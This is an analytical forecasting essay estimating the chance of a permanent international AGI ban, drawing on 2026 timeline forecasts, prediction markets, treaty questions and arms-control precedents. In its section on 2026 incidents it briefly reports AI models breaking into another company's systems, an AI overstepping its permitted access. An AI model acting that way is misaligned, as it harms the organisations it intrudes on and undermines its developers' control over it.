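| It then never fails | 0.1% | 15% | 0.005% | 0.75% |

The chance of never failing is the most uncertain of the three factors, since its high value is 150 times its low one. But adoption could raise the estimate slightly more if it took its high value. The estimate would range from 1 in 250,000 with all three factors at their low values to 4.8% with all three at their high values.

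A forecaster who is unsure about a factor should use the average of its possible values, weighted by their probability. That average may differ a lot from the most likely value. The 5% might reflect a two-thirds chance that no ban could last forever and a one-third chance that the right figure is 15%.

Multiplying probabilities can easily give too low an answer. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of AI that could do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They admitted that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", and warned against overlooking alternative routes to the outcome and failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps. Their 0.4% now looks much too low, but the same warnings apply to forecasting a permanent ban. One alternative route is a second ban after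 the first has lapsed, though this adds little to the probability if developers could reach AGI within a year of the lapse.

The other warning matters because governments frightened enough to adopt a ban might also be unusually good at keeping it. Suppose there is a 7% chance that governments adopt a ban through ordinary diplomacy, and that such a ban has a 40% chance of working at first and, if it does, a 2% chance of never failing. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that they adopt one after a disaster, and that the corresponding chances are then 75% and 12%. The total probability of a ban that never ends is 0.33%, although each factor has about the same average as in the first illustration.

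### How much time is left to adopt a ban?

Governments may have only a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

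The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so its estimate applies only if there is no ban. If a forecaster reads "probably" as 60% and sees a 10% chance of a slowdown that prevents such a system in 2027, the overall chance of the system that year falls to 54%.

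Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. A ban that had to precede minimal AGI might therefore have to take effect within a year or two, while one aimed at full AGI might have until the early 2030s. Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

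Company leaders have an interest in making AI sound imminent, but their recent record is fairly good. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Professional-standard forecasters and AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

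By some accounts it is already too late. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. On one test of how well AI handles unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecaster who thinks Astra is AGI should set the first factor to zero.

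### Why short timelines make adoption less likely

If governments adopt a ban at a constant yearly rate *a* and developers reach AGI at a constant yearly rate *g*, the probability that the ban comes before AGI is *a*/(*a* + *g*).

For a rough value of *a*, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a question on a play-money betting site, stood at 23% in March 2026. It asks about an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033, so the price works out at about 3% a year. Very few people had traded on it, and the price presumably already allows for AGI arriving first, so the true rate could be quite different. The last column of the table shows the effect of a much more alarmed world:

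| Average time until AGI | Ban comes first, at 3% a year | Ban comes first, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 17% |
| 5 years | 13% | 33% |
| 10 years | 23% | 50% |
| 20 years | 38% | 67% |

If the chance of adopting a moratorium is 3% a year, a 10% chance of adoption before AGI implies that AGI is a little under four years away on average. Someone who expects AGI in two years should give adoption a lower probability, unless they also expect a serious scare that would make it more likely.

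Incidents in 2026 changed companies' behaviour faster than some bettors expected. Forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance to a safety pause on all large training runs before 2026. In June 2026, bettors in a market listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave a 13% chance to any of four leading developers pausing any AI research, training or development before 2027. Two months later, OpenAI stopped some of its training after its models broke into another company's systems. By 10 October, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance to Anthropic pausing training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

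These questions differ too much to form a trend. A company can stop training in a day, but the United States and the Soviet Union took 16 years to agree on stronger checks for underground nuclear tests. An incident would also have to come early enough, because if AGI itself caused the disaster, it would be too late for a ban to prevent AGI from ever existing.

Governments might avoid the delays of diplomacy by starting with domestic rules. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could set up rules quickly, order companies to slow down now, and make the slowdown international later. It argues that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal.

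Short timelines also reduce the second factor. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A ban adopted just before AGI would therefore have to restrain more people who already knew nearly everything needed to build it.

### What the published numbers measure

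Published probabilities for a ban or regulatory halt are for much weaker outcomes than a permanent ban. Two of them date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The critic of long pauses gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that human regulation would keep transformative AGI from arriving by 2043, assuming the earlier technical steps succeeded. They also gave a 10% chance that early AGI systems would cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down.

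Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both countries will be parties to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks only whether they will sign one.

The last column gives an outcome that would count as a "yes" even though developers went on to build AGI:

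| Source and date | Probability | What could count |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of long pauses, 2023 | 10–50% | Restrictions that delay advanced AI by 11 years and then end |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 30% | Rules that postpone transformative AGI from 2042 to 2044 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 | An enforced moratorium that collapses after a few months |
| Metaculus (parties to a treaty), July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | A treaty that monitors developers but forbids nothing |
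| Metaculus (signing a treaty), January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 | A monitoring treaty that never enters into force |

The gap between the two Metaculus forecasts shows how unreliable such numbers are. Countries often sign treaties they never ratify, so the second question should have a higher probability. But only 19 people had answered it, and that small sample may explain as much of the gap as the wording does.

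The Manifold question is the closest to the ban considered here. It requires binding limits with real enforcement, adopted either by the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, or by a smaller coalition willing to coerce everyone else. But it measures only adoption, not duration. Multiplying its 23% by the other two illustrative factors gives about 0.6%. That figure errs on the high side, because a moratorium adopted after AGI existed could also count.

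### A long delay is different from never

The critic said explicitly that the restrictions behind the 10% to 50% estimate need not last for ever, so the estimate is not the chance that AGI never arrives. A ban with a steady 3% yearly risk of failure, roughly the rate for past arms treaties, would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% chance of lasting a hundred. Of such bans that lasted ten years, only about one in fifteen would reach a hundred, and none would last for ever.

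A related mistake is to treat the probability that AGI won't be built by a question's closing date as the probability that it will never be built. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that nobody will have built AGI by 2100. That 10% includes worlds where AGI proves unexpectedly hard, where a war has destroyed the chip factories, where a ban is still in force, and where humans have died out. In all but the last, someone might build AGI in 2101. A question that closes in 2100 would resolve "no" in all four cases.

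If a ban is still working on the closing date, that is only slight evidence that it will last forever. Under the mixture of models in which a new ban has a 3.7% chance of lasting forever, a ban that began in 2027 and held until 2043 would have only about a 4.5% chance, because a ban is also likely to last 16 years under the models in which every ban eventually fails.

### What should change the estimate

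A treaty with inspections would change the estimate more than anything else likely to happen soon. If one entered into force before AGI existed, the first factor would rise from 10% to 100% and the overall estimate from 0.25% to 2.5%. Signatures alone would justify a smaller increase, since the nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. A treaty that left out a country able to build AGI would justify little or no increase.

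Once a ban existed, the most informative event might be a serious violation. A forecaster should become more confident that the ban will last if inspectors found a secret project early, the other members stopped it, and the offender accepted new checks. That confidence should fall if a defector revealed the violation years later, even if every member stayed in the treaty. The forecaster should also raise the probability if the ban survived a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing, especially if the new leader had opposed it.

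Slower algorithmic progress under the restrictions would be good evidence that enforcement could last. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, small clusters would stay harmless for more than twice as long. But a forecaster should raise the probability of a permanent ban only if the rate kept falling, and would have to allow for unmeasured secret research.

Success in alignment should lower the estimate, because governments that trusted AGI would have less reason to ban it. A leak of a leading model's methods or weights should also lower it.

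Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would delay transformative AGI past 2042, mostly because an invasion of Taiwan would probably cut off the world's main supply of advanced AI chips for years. The delay would give governments more time to adopt a ban, but a war over Taiwan would also make the United States and China much less willing to agree on one.
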